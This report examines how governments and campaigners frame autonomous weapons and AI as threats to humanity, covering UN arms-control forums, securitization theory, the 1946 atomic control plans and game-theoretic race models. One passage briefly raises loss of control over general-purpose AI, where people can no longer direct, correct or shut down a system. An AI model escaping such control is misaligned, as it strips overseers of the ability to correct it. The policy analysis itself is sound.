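# How governments describe AI and autonomous weapons as threats to humanity in arms-control talks

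## What "a threat to humanity" means, and where states negotiate about weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, and they disagree about whether a new treaty is needed to ban some of them and regulate the rest. They also disagree about how to describe the problem. Some governments, UN officials and the Holy See speak of a danger to humanity as a whole. Other governments, including the main producers of these weapons, reject that description or accept only part of it. Political scientists call this framing, which means describing an issue so that some aspects stand out and a particular remedy seems to follow.

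On 25 August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), called on governments to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Their joint appeal, which the ICRC published that day, ends with the sentence "Innovation must serve humanity – not endanger it." Hardly any diplomat would object to that, partly because "humanity" has at least three senses in these talks.

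### Species, law and dignity

Humanity can mean the human species, in which case a threat to humanity is an existential one, a danger to human survival or to civilisation. Governments seldom say this about autonomous weapons as such. In the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), Guterres's summary of their views, states came closest when they discussed nuclear war. Several feared that someone might arm autonomous systems with nuclear weapons. Kiribati, a Pacific island state that lived through 33 nuclear tests between 1957 and 1962, demanded that nuclear powers never let autonomous systems run their nuclear command. Guterres said that "Humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm" in remarks that Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported, and asked that humans alone decide on any use of nuclear weapons. In all these statements, the danger to civilisation comes from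 nuclear weapons, and autonomy makes their use more likely.

Lawyers also use "humanity" to mean a standard of humane conduct. The Martens clause, named after a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague peace conference, holds that where no treaty covers a case, people remain under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Several states told Guterres that using autonomous weapons without human control would probably violate the clause. In this sense, a threat to humanity is a threat to the protection that the laws of war give to civilians, prisoners and the wounded, and an attack on one village can breach that protection without endangering the species.

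Another objection concerns human dignity. Costa Rica told Guterres that leaving life-and-death decisions to a machine "reduces human beings to mere data points". On this view, even a weapon that made no mistakes and never hit a civilian would wrong the soldiers it killed. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of more than 270 campaign groups, told a UN committee that it works against "threats to humanity and human dignity".

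The remedies differ too. Someone worried about human survival will want to keep machines out of nuclear launch decisions. Someone worried about the laws of war can accept autonomous weapons if their targets, area and duration of use are limited and a commander can foresee what they will do. Someone worried about dignity will want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, however accurate they are. In August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric wrote of a "moral red line" and eroding legal protections, but did not mention extinction. Their arguments concern law and dignity, although their closing sentence could be read as a warning about human survival.

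### Which weapons

The US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon covers any weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes a missile-defence battery whose radar picks up an incoming rocket and whose computer works out the path and fires an interceptor, because a human would be too slow. It also includes a drone that flies over a front line, compares what its camera records with a stored profile of a person, and dives at whatever matches. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that landmines fit the definition too.

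Several states told Guterres that they would leave missile defence out. They argued that such systems are defensive, that their algorithms are deterministic (the same input always gives the same output), and that armies have used them for decades without legal controversy. Most campaigners are thinking of drones that hunt people, and the facts about those are harder to establish. According to Semafor, Ukraine reportedly killed Russian soldiers with AI-powered drones as early as 2024, but PBS noted in August 2026 that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use of autonomous weapons. Yet the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), published the same month, describes them as "already a reality". The confusion is partly about definitions, because autonomous weapons are decades old if the term includes interceptors and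 recent if it covers only drones that hunt people. Outsiders examining the wreckage can also rarely tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

A government can also avoid the issue by defining autonomous weapons narrowly. The British defence ministry used to define "autonomous" systems as those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that this was the definition's purpose. They also criticise the wording that states agreed in Geneva in 2026, which covers systems able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Debris from an intercepted missile can fall on a town and kill people, so a purely defensive system might qualify.

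Two related technologies should be distinguished from autonomous weapons. The first is AI decision support, software that, for example, ranks possible targets and recommends some of them to an officer, who then decides. The officer's part may be small, and several states told Guterres that human input with no real effect on the choice of target should not count. The second is general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, which is not a weapon. The fear about it is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The best-known warnings of human extinction concern general-purpose AI, but a listener can easily apply them to autonomous weapons, which do not need AI.

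### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

In international relations, securitization theory describes what speakers do when they call something a threat to survival. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in 1998, and *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) sets out its parts. A speaker with some authority, such as a minister or a respected scientist, tells an audience that a threat endangers the survival of something they value. This "referent object" has usually been a state. The speaker then asks the audience to accept exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that ordinary politics would not allow. If the audience agrees, the issue has become a security issue. The theory leaves open whether the danger is real.

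The joint appeal of August 2026 only partly fits this scheme. It has speakers with authority, an audience of governments and considerable urgency. But Guterres and Spoljaric requested a treaty, which is not an exceptional measure because governments would negotiate it in an existing forum under its existing rules.

Macrosecuritization means presenting something as a threat to more than a single state, such as to humanity as a whole. This common danger is supposed to encompass many national worries. The clearest AI example in Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells is the one-sentence statement released in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation. Its signatories asked governments to rank the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Attempts at macrosecuritization have mostly failed because great powers put their rivalry first.

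Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also looked at how Americans in positions of influence talk about AI. They assembled 25 "speech acts" (official documents, statements by technical organisations, and articles from CNN and *The New York Times*), tagged passages with 30 codes such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often the codes appeared, alone and together. Two ways of talking emerged. In threat-based language there is an enemy, the harm is direct and the answer is defence. Risk-based language deals in conditions that might lead to harm later, and the answer is precaution and regulation. The contrast is sharpest between two official texts:

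| Share of all coded passages | President Biden's executive order on AI (2023) | National Security Commission on AI (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| "Regulation" | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| "Militarization" | 1.60% | 10.67% |

The commission, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times, while most of the technical organisations wrote about humanity as a whole. Some of them described risks and asked for research and international governance, but the Center for AI Safety described a threat.

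The sample is small and entirely American, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose the texts themselves, and a word count cannot show that the words caused a policy. A commission on national security will write about adversaries whatever its members believe about AI. Still, the distinction also applies to the talks in Geneva. A government can call autonomous weapons a danger to everyone and then ask for testing, operator training and a way to switch the weapon off. That is risk language, with humanity as the thing to be protected. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the risk approach because they expect it to last longer and leave more room for cooperation than a search for enemies.

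### Who speaks for humanity

Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, proposed a framework called "existential security", centred on the survival of humankind. He argued that humans now make things that could bring down civilisation or end the species, and that neither of the two established ways of thinking about security is adequate to these threats. In his view, national security may even add to the danger, because a state that arms itself against its rivals can raise the risk for everybody.

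Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit Sears with stating openly what others had assumed, but disagree with most of the argument. They point out that somebody has to decide who belongs to "humanity" and what it needs, and that people who claimed to act for humanity or civilisation have in the past excluded others from both and done violence to them. They think focusing on risks instead of threats makes this worse, because threats are specific while risks are everywhere, and a politics that treats every risk to the species as an emergency has no obvious stopping point. They also doubt that the logic of national security, in which a sovereign declares the exception, can be applied to the whole planet without a sovereign. The result could be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

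The objection is serious when the proposed remedy is global surveillance or a power to intervene, as in the proposals Hobson and Corry have in mind. It is weaker against the weapons talks, because Costa Rica, which has no army, and Kiribati are not dominant powers, and the treaty they want would restrict strong states more than weak ones. But some states that favour a treaty share the suspicion behind the objection. Egypt, which wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, told Guterres in the same reply that international initiatives on military AI must not introduce arbitrary oversight or discriminatory export controls.

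### Forums and their rules

Where governments meet determines how many of them must agree, and four routes are open to them.

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | 128 parties | Consensus: one objection blocks | Can add a protocol, which binds the states that join it |
| UN General Assembly and its First Committee, which deals with disarmament | All UN members | Majority vote | Recommends; can also start treaty negotiations |
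| UN Security Council | 15 members | Nine votes, and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States | Can bind all UN members |
| Treaty conference outside the UN | States that choose to come | Rules the participants set | Binds the states that join |

Most of the work on autonomous weapons has taken place under the CCW, in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Its last mandate was to formulate "by consensus" the elements of a possible instrument. By August 2026, 66 of the 128 CCW parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). That would be a narrow majority in a vote, but it is far short of consensus. All the parties did agree on a set of elements on 4 September, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced. They left the choice of next steps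 to the convention's review conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026.

Landmines are the precedent for negotiating outside the CCW. In 1996 the CCW parties could agree only to restrict anti-personnel mines, so Canada invited willing governments to write a ban among themselves, and they signed it in Ottawa the next year. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) calls for a new forum for autonomous weapons as well. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* reports that some governments want to keep the discussion solely in the CCW, where the leading military powers take part, while others would take it to the General Assembly or elsewhere. The states that build the weapons may not join a stronger treaty.

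Consensus requires wording that no party will refuse. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS, the UN's term) offers elements of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature", a phrase that supporters of a treaty and supporters of a voluntary declaration can both accept. Delegates can spend hours on a single adjective. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a dispute in September 2025 over the word "lethal", which Ireland, Mexico, Switzerland and many others thought unnecessary. The chair kept the word and added a paragraph to define it.

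No part of such a text is final until all of it is agreed, so a few delegations can reopen it on the last day. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria complained afterwards that this had happened in 2026 and that the text had lost important paragraphs as a result. Agreed wording can also mean less than it seems to. Turkey accepted "control" and "human judgment" in the agreed text and then stated, according to a United Nations transcript, that neither term set a new legal standard.

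Majority voting allows stronger language but doesn't guarantee it. The preamble of the UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which passed by vote, refers to "serious challenges". Stop Killer Robots (2025) called the result "a modest approach", written to support the GGE without prejudging its outcome. The strongest language comes from people who don't need others to agree. In his 2024 report, Guterres summarised governments' views in phrases like "concern was expressed", but when he gave his own view a few pages later, he called machines with the power to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant".

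## The atomic bomb and the argument that short-term self-interest drives arms races

Diplomats have argued about weapons in terms of human survival since the United Nations' first year. On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly, in its first resolution, created an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it to propose ways of removing atomic bombs "from national armaments" while sharing the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The United States had dropped two atomic bombs on Japan five months earlier, and no other country could yet make one. The Americans and the Soviets each offered the commission a plan to eliminate the weapon in the name of humanity, but within a year the talks had failed. Austria's foreign minister referred to this period in 2024 when he called the rise of autonomous weapons an "Oppenheimer moment". The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the bomb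 and, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, was the main author of the first detailed American plan to control it.

### Ownership instead of inspection

In January 1946 the State Department asked five consultants to design a system for controlling atomic energy. They were Oppenheimer, three company executives and the chair, David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), they unanimously rejected their starting point, the idea most people had after Hiroshima of outlawing the bomb by treaty and sending inspectors to check that governments obeyed. Historians call the document the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the senior State Department official who oversaw it.

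Inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions, because most of the steps in making fuel for power stations are the same as those in making bombs. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would question staff of every rank as well as read the instruments. The consultants doubted that able people would take such a job, for which the motive was "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". They also expected inspectors to fall behind the science and so miss types of factory they had never heard of. They considered national rivalry the main problem, "the heart of the difficulty", because a government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a strong reason to start a secret programme itself.

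They proposed taking the dangerous work away from states. A UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium mines and run the enrichment plants, while countries kept their laboratories and power stations under licence. This would make cheating much easier to recognise, because any enrichment plant not run by the Authority would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove what it was for. The Authority would also spread its plants over many countries, so that no state would be far behind if the scheme collapsed.

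The consultants left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee insisted that the plan did not require the country to stop at the outset. It also estimated that merely explaining the proposal at the UN might reveal enough to shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.

### Two plans in five days

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), opens with the words "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead", "the quick" being an old word for the living. He told the delegates that they had to choose "World Peace or World Destruction". He argued that the peoples of the world would not accept "mouthings about narrow sovereignty" and that an arms race had never kept the peace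 for long. Baruch thus joined two claims that this report follows through later cases, that a weapon threatens everyone and that national self-interest is an obstacle to removing the threat.

Baruch proposed a tougher plan than the consultants had, with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and no great-power veto over it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that he also shifted mining and refining back towards private industry. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of those it had until the whole system was working.

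Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty that reversed the order. States would ban the bomb, destroy all stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violations, which the draft called a crime against humanity. He insisted on keeping the veto "in any circumstances", according to N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch | Gromyko |
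|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | UN authority owns and runs them | UN authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| American bombs | Given up at a late stage, date open | Given up once control works | Destroyed within three months |
| Response to cheating | Early warning, so that other states can act | Fixed penalties, no veto | National law and the Security Council, with veto |

The two governments agreed in public about what was in danger but disagreed about who should take the first risk. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, thought the Soviets had a point. He saw them as having two bargaining advantages, which were that the Americans didn't know how far Soviet scientists had got or how much uranium the Soviets had. The early survey of uranium deposits that Baruch proposed would take away at least one of these advantages, while the Americans kept their bombs, their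 factories and the option of walking away. Gromyko's treaty looked just as lopsided to the Americans, since it asked for disarmament within three months and offered little assurance that the Soviet Union wasn't building a bomb in the meantime. In July Gromyko told a closed meeting that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated and that only cooperation could guarantee control, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

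The Soviet position changed in the autumn, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, which draws on cables from Stalin's papers. In October a scientific adviser warned that Soviet diplomats looked weak because they seemed to oppose any verification. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, then proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved the wording on 9 November. In December the First Committee unanimously adopted a general resolution on reducing armaments, and much of the text came from Molotov.

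At the end of December, the Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a dispatch in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Gromyko had again asked for an early ban, but the majority wanted any ban to be part of a comprehensive control treaty. The plan could not proceed without the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A US Energy Department history, OSTI's *international control*, calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947".

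Neither side may have wanted a deal by then. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had of a deal by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda, and that the Soviets also valued the talks for propaganda and information. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

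The language of survival still helped to create the commission, and it made it politically damaging for either government to be seen leaving the talks. It also left Baruch less room to negotiate. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann both thought the veto strategically irrelevant, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's approval. But Baruch had presented the veto to the American public as a matter of life and death, so he could hardly trade it away.

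In the late 1940s, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell responded to the deadlock by calling for the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war while the Soviets still had no bomb. By 1955 both countries had hydrogen weapons, and Russell had reversed his position. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which he read out in London that July and which Albert Einstein and nine other scientists also signed, asked governments to renounce war and readers to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". The signatories admitted that the word "mankind" feels vague and abstract to most people, who find it hard to imagine that they and their children are in danger. They also explained that a ban on hydrogen bombs alone would not last once a war began, because both sides would start making them to avoid losing to a side that did.

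### The race as a game

That last point is the core of the race argument, the claim that states pursuing short-term advantage build technology that leaves all of them worse off. A small game makes the logic exact. Two governments each decide whether to build a weapon or to hold back, and the numbers are what one of them gets:

| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
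| Build | 4 | 1 |

If the rival holds back, a government gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If the rival builds, the government gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Building is better either way, so both governments build and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when neither government is wicked or foolish.

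Arms competition goes on for years, however, and a government that cheats today may pay for it later. Let δ (delta) be the weight a government gives to the next round, so that a gain one round away counts δ times as much as the same gain now. Suppose also that each side restrains until the other builds, and from then on builds for ever. Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A cheat gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

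δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

This is a low bar. A government need care only a third as much about next year as about this one.

The δ needed for restraint rises quickly the longer cheating stays hidden. If cheating takes five rounds to detect, the cheat collects 4 five times before the punishment starts, and restraint holds only if δ⁵ ≥ 1/3, which means a δ of at least about 0.80. A head of government who has a one-in-four chance of losing office each year, and doesn't care what happens afterwards, has a δ of 0.75 even if otherwise perfectly patient. That is high enough to sustain a treaty if breaches are detected at once, but not if they stay secret for five years.

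Short-sightedness and poor verification therefore do the same damage, and reducing one can offset an increase in the other. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan was meant to improve verification, since a banned plant is easier to detect than an intention to build weapons. The fear that violations would be detected too slowly was also reasonable. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, came four years after Stalin ordered work on the bomb, yet it surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

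Limits on autonomous weapons are harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. An inspector can find an enrichment plant, but the only difference between a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that doesn't may be its software. Zaidi and Dafoe list verification as one way in which nuclear technology is a poor analogy for AI. In the game's terms, a ban on autonomous weapons would need more patient governments than a ban on nuclear tests, or some way of inspecting the software.

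The game also has two limits when applied to 1946. Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't ensure it, because two governments that expect each other to build will keep building, however patient they are. The more serious limit is that the game's payoffs only fit governments that prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming, and many American officials didn't. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, and these officials saw the bomb as the only thing that could stop the Soviet army in Europe. A government that prefers an armed standoff to a disarmed world isn't trapped in an arms race, so appeals to its long-term interest won't persuade it to stop.

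### A risk that falls due later

The payoffs so far don't include the catastrophe that Baruch and Russell were talking about. Suppose keeping a weapon carries a 1% chance of disaster each year. The chance of disaster is then about 4% over a four-year term of office (1 − 0.99⁴) and about 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Each leader will probably leave office before anything happens, and can truthfully say that the policy has worked so far.

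*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, uses this pattern to explain the atomic bomb. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, but if deterrence fails, the war will be far worse than those it prevented. The article calls the neglect of rare, enormous threats the "tragedy of the uncommons", a phrase associated with the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener. In the better-known tragedy of the commons, herders ruin a shared pasture, and anyone can see the damage accumulate. A rare catastrophe comes without that warning, and few people now alive have experienced nuclear war.

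Neglect is only part of the problem, because most of the expected harm falls on other people. Suppose a nuclear arsenal is worth 1 unit a year to the citizens of the country that owns it, and each year there is a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would do 150 units of harm to the world, 50 of them to those citizens. Their expected loss is half a unit a year, so the arsenal benefits them on balance. The expected loss for everyone, including foreigners and people not yet born, is 1.5 units a year, which is more than the arsenal is worth. Each later generation faces the same incentive until a war happens.

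Few voters calculate like this. Howard Schuman and colleagues found in 1986 that Americans saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future, and unemployment or inflation as an immediate problem. Many also felt they could do nothing about nuclear war.

By the time a danger becomes clear, it may be hard to undo. In 1945 and 1946 scientists and many politicians wanted international control, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it seriously. The combined American and Soviet stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, and alliances, military careers and theories of strategy came to depend on these weapons. The article treats this lock-in as a case of the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British writer David Collingridge, in which a new technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects. The political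 scientist Rabitz has a similar theory of international regulation, in which uncertainty prevents robust cooperation at first and lock-in limits what states can do once they know more.

The history of ideas about nuclear weapons fits this argument fairly well. Deudney, in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, traces the view that nuclear weapons require a new world political order. This view dominated the debate from 1945 to about 1960, and was already flourishing before anyone had built a large arsenal or understood the ecological effects of nuclear war. As the arsenals grew, the debate turned to how many weapons deterrence required. But lock-in can weaken. Deudney also describes test bans, American-Soviet treaties that cut the arsenals, and states that gave up nuclear programmes or never started them.

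### Why the appeal to humanity failed

Securitization theorists ask the narrower question of why presenting the bomb as a threat to all humanity did not produce exceptional measures. Sears, whose idea of "existential security" came up earlier, blamed great-power rivalry, in which appeals on behalf of the nation prevail over appeals on behalf of humanity. On this account, the wording of Baruch's speech hardly mattered, because Washington and Moscow each saw the other as the threat and a bomb of its own as protection.

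Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, agrees with Sears that humanity's survival should come first, but thinks the idea will fail unless states see that survival as part of their own national security. Although a nuclear war would destroy the state along with everyone else, he argues that states resist this view because of ontological security, their need for a stable sense of what they are. Governments that have built their identity around nuclear weapons see disarmament as a threat to that identity, even where keeping the weapons endangers their survival. This may help explain why nuclear powers keep their arsenals today, but it can't explain the Soviet Union's position in 1946, when it had no nuclear weapons.

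Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), two scholars at MGIMO University in Moscow, offer a different explanation in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*. They start from the premise that modern sovereign states plan as if they and the world will last indefinitely. Anyone who warns that a weapon could end humanity is therefore also challenging the system of states. Policymakers inside that system tend to "eternalize" the threat, reinterpreting it as something humanity can live with forever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find this pattern in the 1940s talks on atomic energy and in the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992.

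Their argument is hard to reconcile with the complaint about short-term interest. If they are right, officials fail to act because they assume the future is endless, and telling them to think further ahead won't help much. The 1% example suggests how both could be true, since people can easily mistake a risk that looks tolerable in one year for one that humanity can tolerate indefinitely.

### When only one side can win

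The repeated game assumes a next round. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race without one. Several teams compete to build a very powerful AI, and the first to finish takes the prize. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

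The last factor is enmity, e, which measures how much a team would mind a rival winning safely. If e is 0, the team is as happy with the rival's success as with its own. If e is 1, it considers the rival's success no better than a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by an amount d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − d, and winning would then be worth about s − d to the follower. If the follower stays behind, the leader's victory is worth (1 − e)s to it, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower stays behind as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − d, which means s ≤ d/e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the highest safety level that keeps the follower behind is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity raises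 that safety level to 0.4.

More enmity thus means more danger, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that additional teams can also raise it. They were surprised to find that information can too, since teams that learn they are almost level have to cut nearly every precaution. Better information had the opposite effect in the repeated game, where it protected restraint, because knowing whether a rival is keeping a promise makes promises worth more. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more to lose by slowing down.

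The model suits a technology whose first owner gains a decisive and lasting advantage. The atomic bomb fit it poorly, because the American monopoly lasted four years and gave less leverage over Stalin than was hoped by the officials who, in 1945, called the bomb "the winning weapon". Autonomous drones fit even less well, since many countries can make them and nobody wins by being first. But as in the model, their developers still face pressure to shorten testing when a rival seems close.

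### Fear and domestic politics

A government may also build a weapon without wanting any advantage from it. In what political scientists call a "security dilemma", the steps one state takes to feel safe make its neighbour feel less safe, and the neighbour responds in kind. The corresponding game in game theory is the stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though each is tempted to chase a passing hare.

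The earlier table becomes a stag hunt if the lone builder receives 2 instead of 4. A government that is sure its rival will show restraint then prefers restraint too, because 3 is more than 2. If it thinks the rival will show restraint with probability p, restraint brings 3p on average and building brings 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better only if p is above one half. If being the only unarmed state would be a disaster, worth −3 instead of 0, the government must be more than 80% confident. Two governments that both want peace can easily be less confident than that.

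In March 1946, Barnard and colleagues described suspicion and fear as motives for secret work, and the later record supports them. Soviet officials worried, with good reason, that foreign inspectors would find their plants and mark them for attack. Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay all argued for using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, as did several well-known columnists. The Americans, meanwhile, could not have ruled out a hidden programme with any level of inspection that Stalin would accept. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given the Americans enough information without appearing to the Soviets to threaten their state's survival.

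A government that refuses inspectors because it fears an air raid is not putting pride before humanity, and lecturing it about selfishness will not reassure it. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, therefore draws too simple a moral from the case when it blames countries' resistance to giving up sovereignty "even when doing so would be in humanity's best interest". That description of the outcome is accurate enough, but it does not account for governments' fear of attack.

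Stalin is a difficult case for the short-term version of the argument because he faced no election and was willing to wait for results. He committed a ruined country to a programme that could not produce a bomb for years and that, by one historian's estimate, cost more than the American one. The evidence of short-term thinking is much stronger for the Americans. Most of their policymakers looked no more than about a decade ahead, and many were sure the United States could keep its lead for that long. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

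Domestic politics also shaped the American position. Truman chose Baruch largely because conservatives in Congress would accept him, and soon regretted it. Baruch rewrote the consultants' plan in part because he refused to be their "messenger boy". Meanwhile, Congress was deciding whether soldiers or civilians should run the country's atomic programme. This dispute split opinion along party lines and used up the energy of scientists who might otherwise have campaigned for international control. The armed services competed for atomic budgets. All these people could have acted as they did without any view about humanity's future, and some were pursuing interests narrower than the nation's.

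Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each strong enough to bring it about. They think control might have succeeded if policymakers had been radically more long-sighted, if the two powers had been equal in strength, or if they had had less to quarrel about in Europe and Asia, but that better procedures alone would probably not have been enough. They also warn that this is one case, and that a single shock could have changed its outcome. The case shows that short-term interest can help to wreck an agreement on a weapon that both sides describe as a danger to mankind, but not that removing that interest would have saved the agreement.

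### Is there a race at all?

Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI did not meet the usual definition of an arms race. Scholars use the term for rivals whose military spending rises unusually fast, and AI then made up only a small part of defence budgets. Scharre did see dangers in the competition, including a faster pace of battle and the temptation to field systems before they were properly tested. But he thought that believing in a race could itself lead governments to test systems inadequately.

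Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had made a related case in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one, and argued that the talk does harm even when no race is under way. They said it makes rivals feel less secure, presents a technology with many uses as a contest with one winner, and makes governments less willing to discuss safety with each other. Their warning applies to anyone who uses the race metaphor, most obviously American officials who speak of staying ahead of China.

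Whether talk of an arms race can help cause one depends on which game governments are playing. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, talk makes no difference, because building is the better choice whatever the rival does. In a stag hunt, talk can decide the outcome, because each government prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will too. For example, a government might hold back if it thinks its rival is 60% likely to do the same, but build if a year of speeches about a race lowers that estimate to 40%. The rival would then see this and build too, starting the race the speeches described.

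The race argument is one of the best that treaty supporters have, because it explains why voluntary restraint is unlikely to last and why states might want a rule that binds their rivals as well as themselves. But a diplomat who tells the General Assembly that the military powers are all racing for advantage also gives a nervous government a reason to join the race. Baruch had the same difficulty in 1946. He asked the Soviets to trust an international authority in a speech that dwelt on cheating, secret preparation and punishment, while American factories kept making bombs.

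## The first decade of talks on killer robots, 2013 to 2023

Governments took up autonomous weapons at an earlier stage than atomic bombs, which the United States already had when Baruch and Gromyko presented their plans. In 2013 some missile defences and radar-hunting drones could already attack without further orders, but no army had openly sent a machine to hunt people on its own. Campaigners saw a chance to act before states had arsenals to protect, but they also had no victims to point to, and for years they could not interest even the large disarmament organisations.

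### From "science fiction" to a campaign

Academics had been warning about military robots since 2004. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, called for an international code of conduct in 2007, and in 2009 he and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Established campaigners were bemused, and one said that year, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, tells this story in the opening pages of her book *"Lost" Causes*, which were posted on the blog Duck of Minerva. She writes that as late as spring 2011, no campaign group formally had autonomous weapons on its agenda.

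Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the ICRC, discussed autonomous weapons in a speech in September 2011. In its 50-page report *Losing Humanity*, released in November 2012, Human Rights Watch (2012) asked governments to ban fully autonomous weapons in advance because of the danger to civilians. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in London in April 2013, and 29 organisations had joined by mid-May.

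Carpenter argues that a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers. Smaller groups wait for the ICRC or Human Rights Watch to take up a cause, and a cause that both ignore rarely gets far, however hard its supporters work. She gives depleted uranium weapons as an example of an issue the gatekeepers never took up. She thinks they judge a new issue partly on its merits and partly on how it would affect their relations with other organisations.

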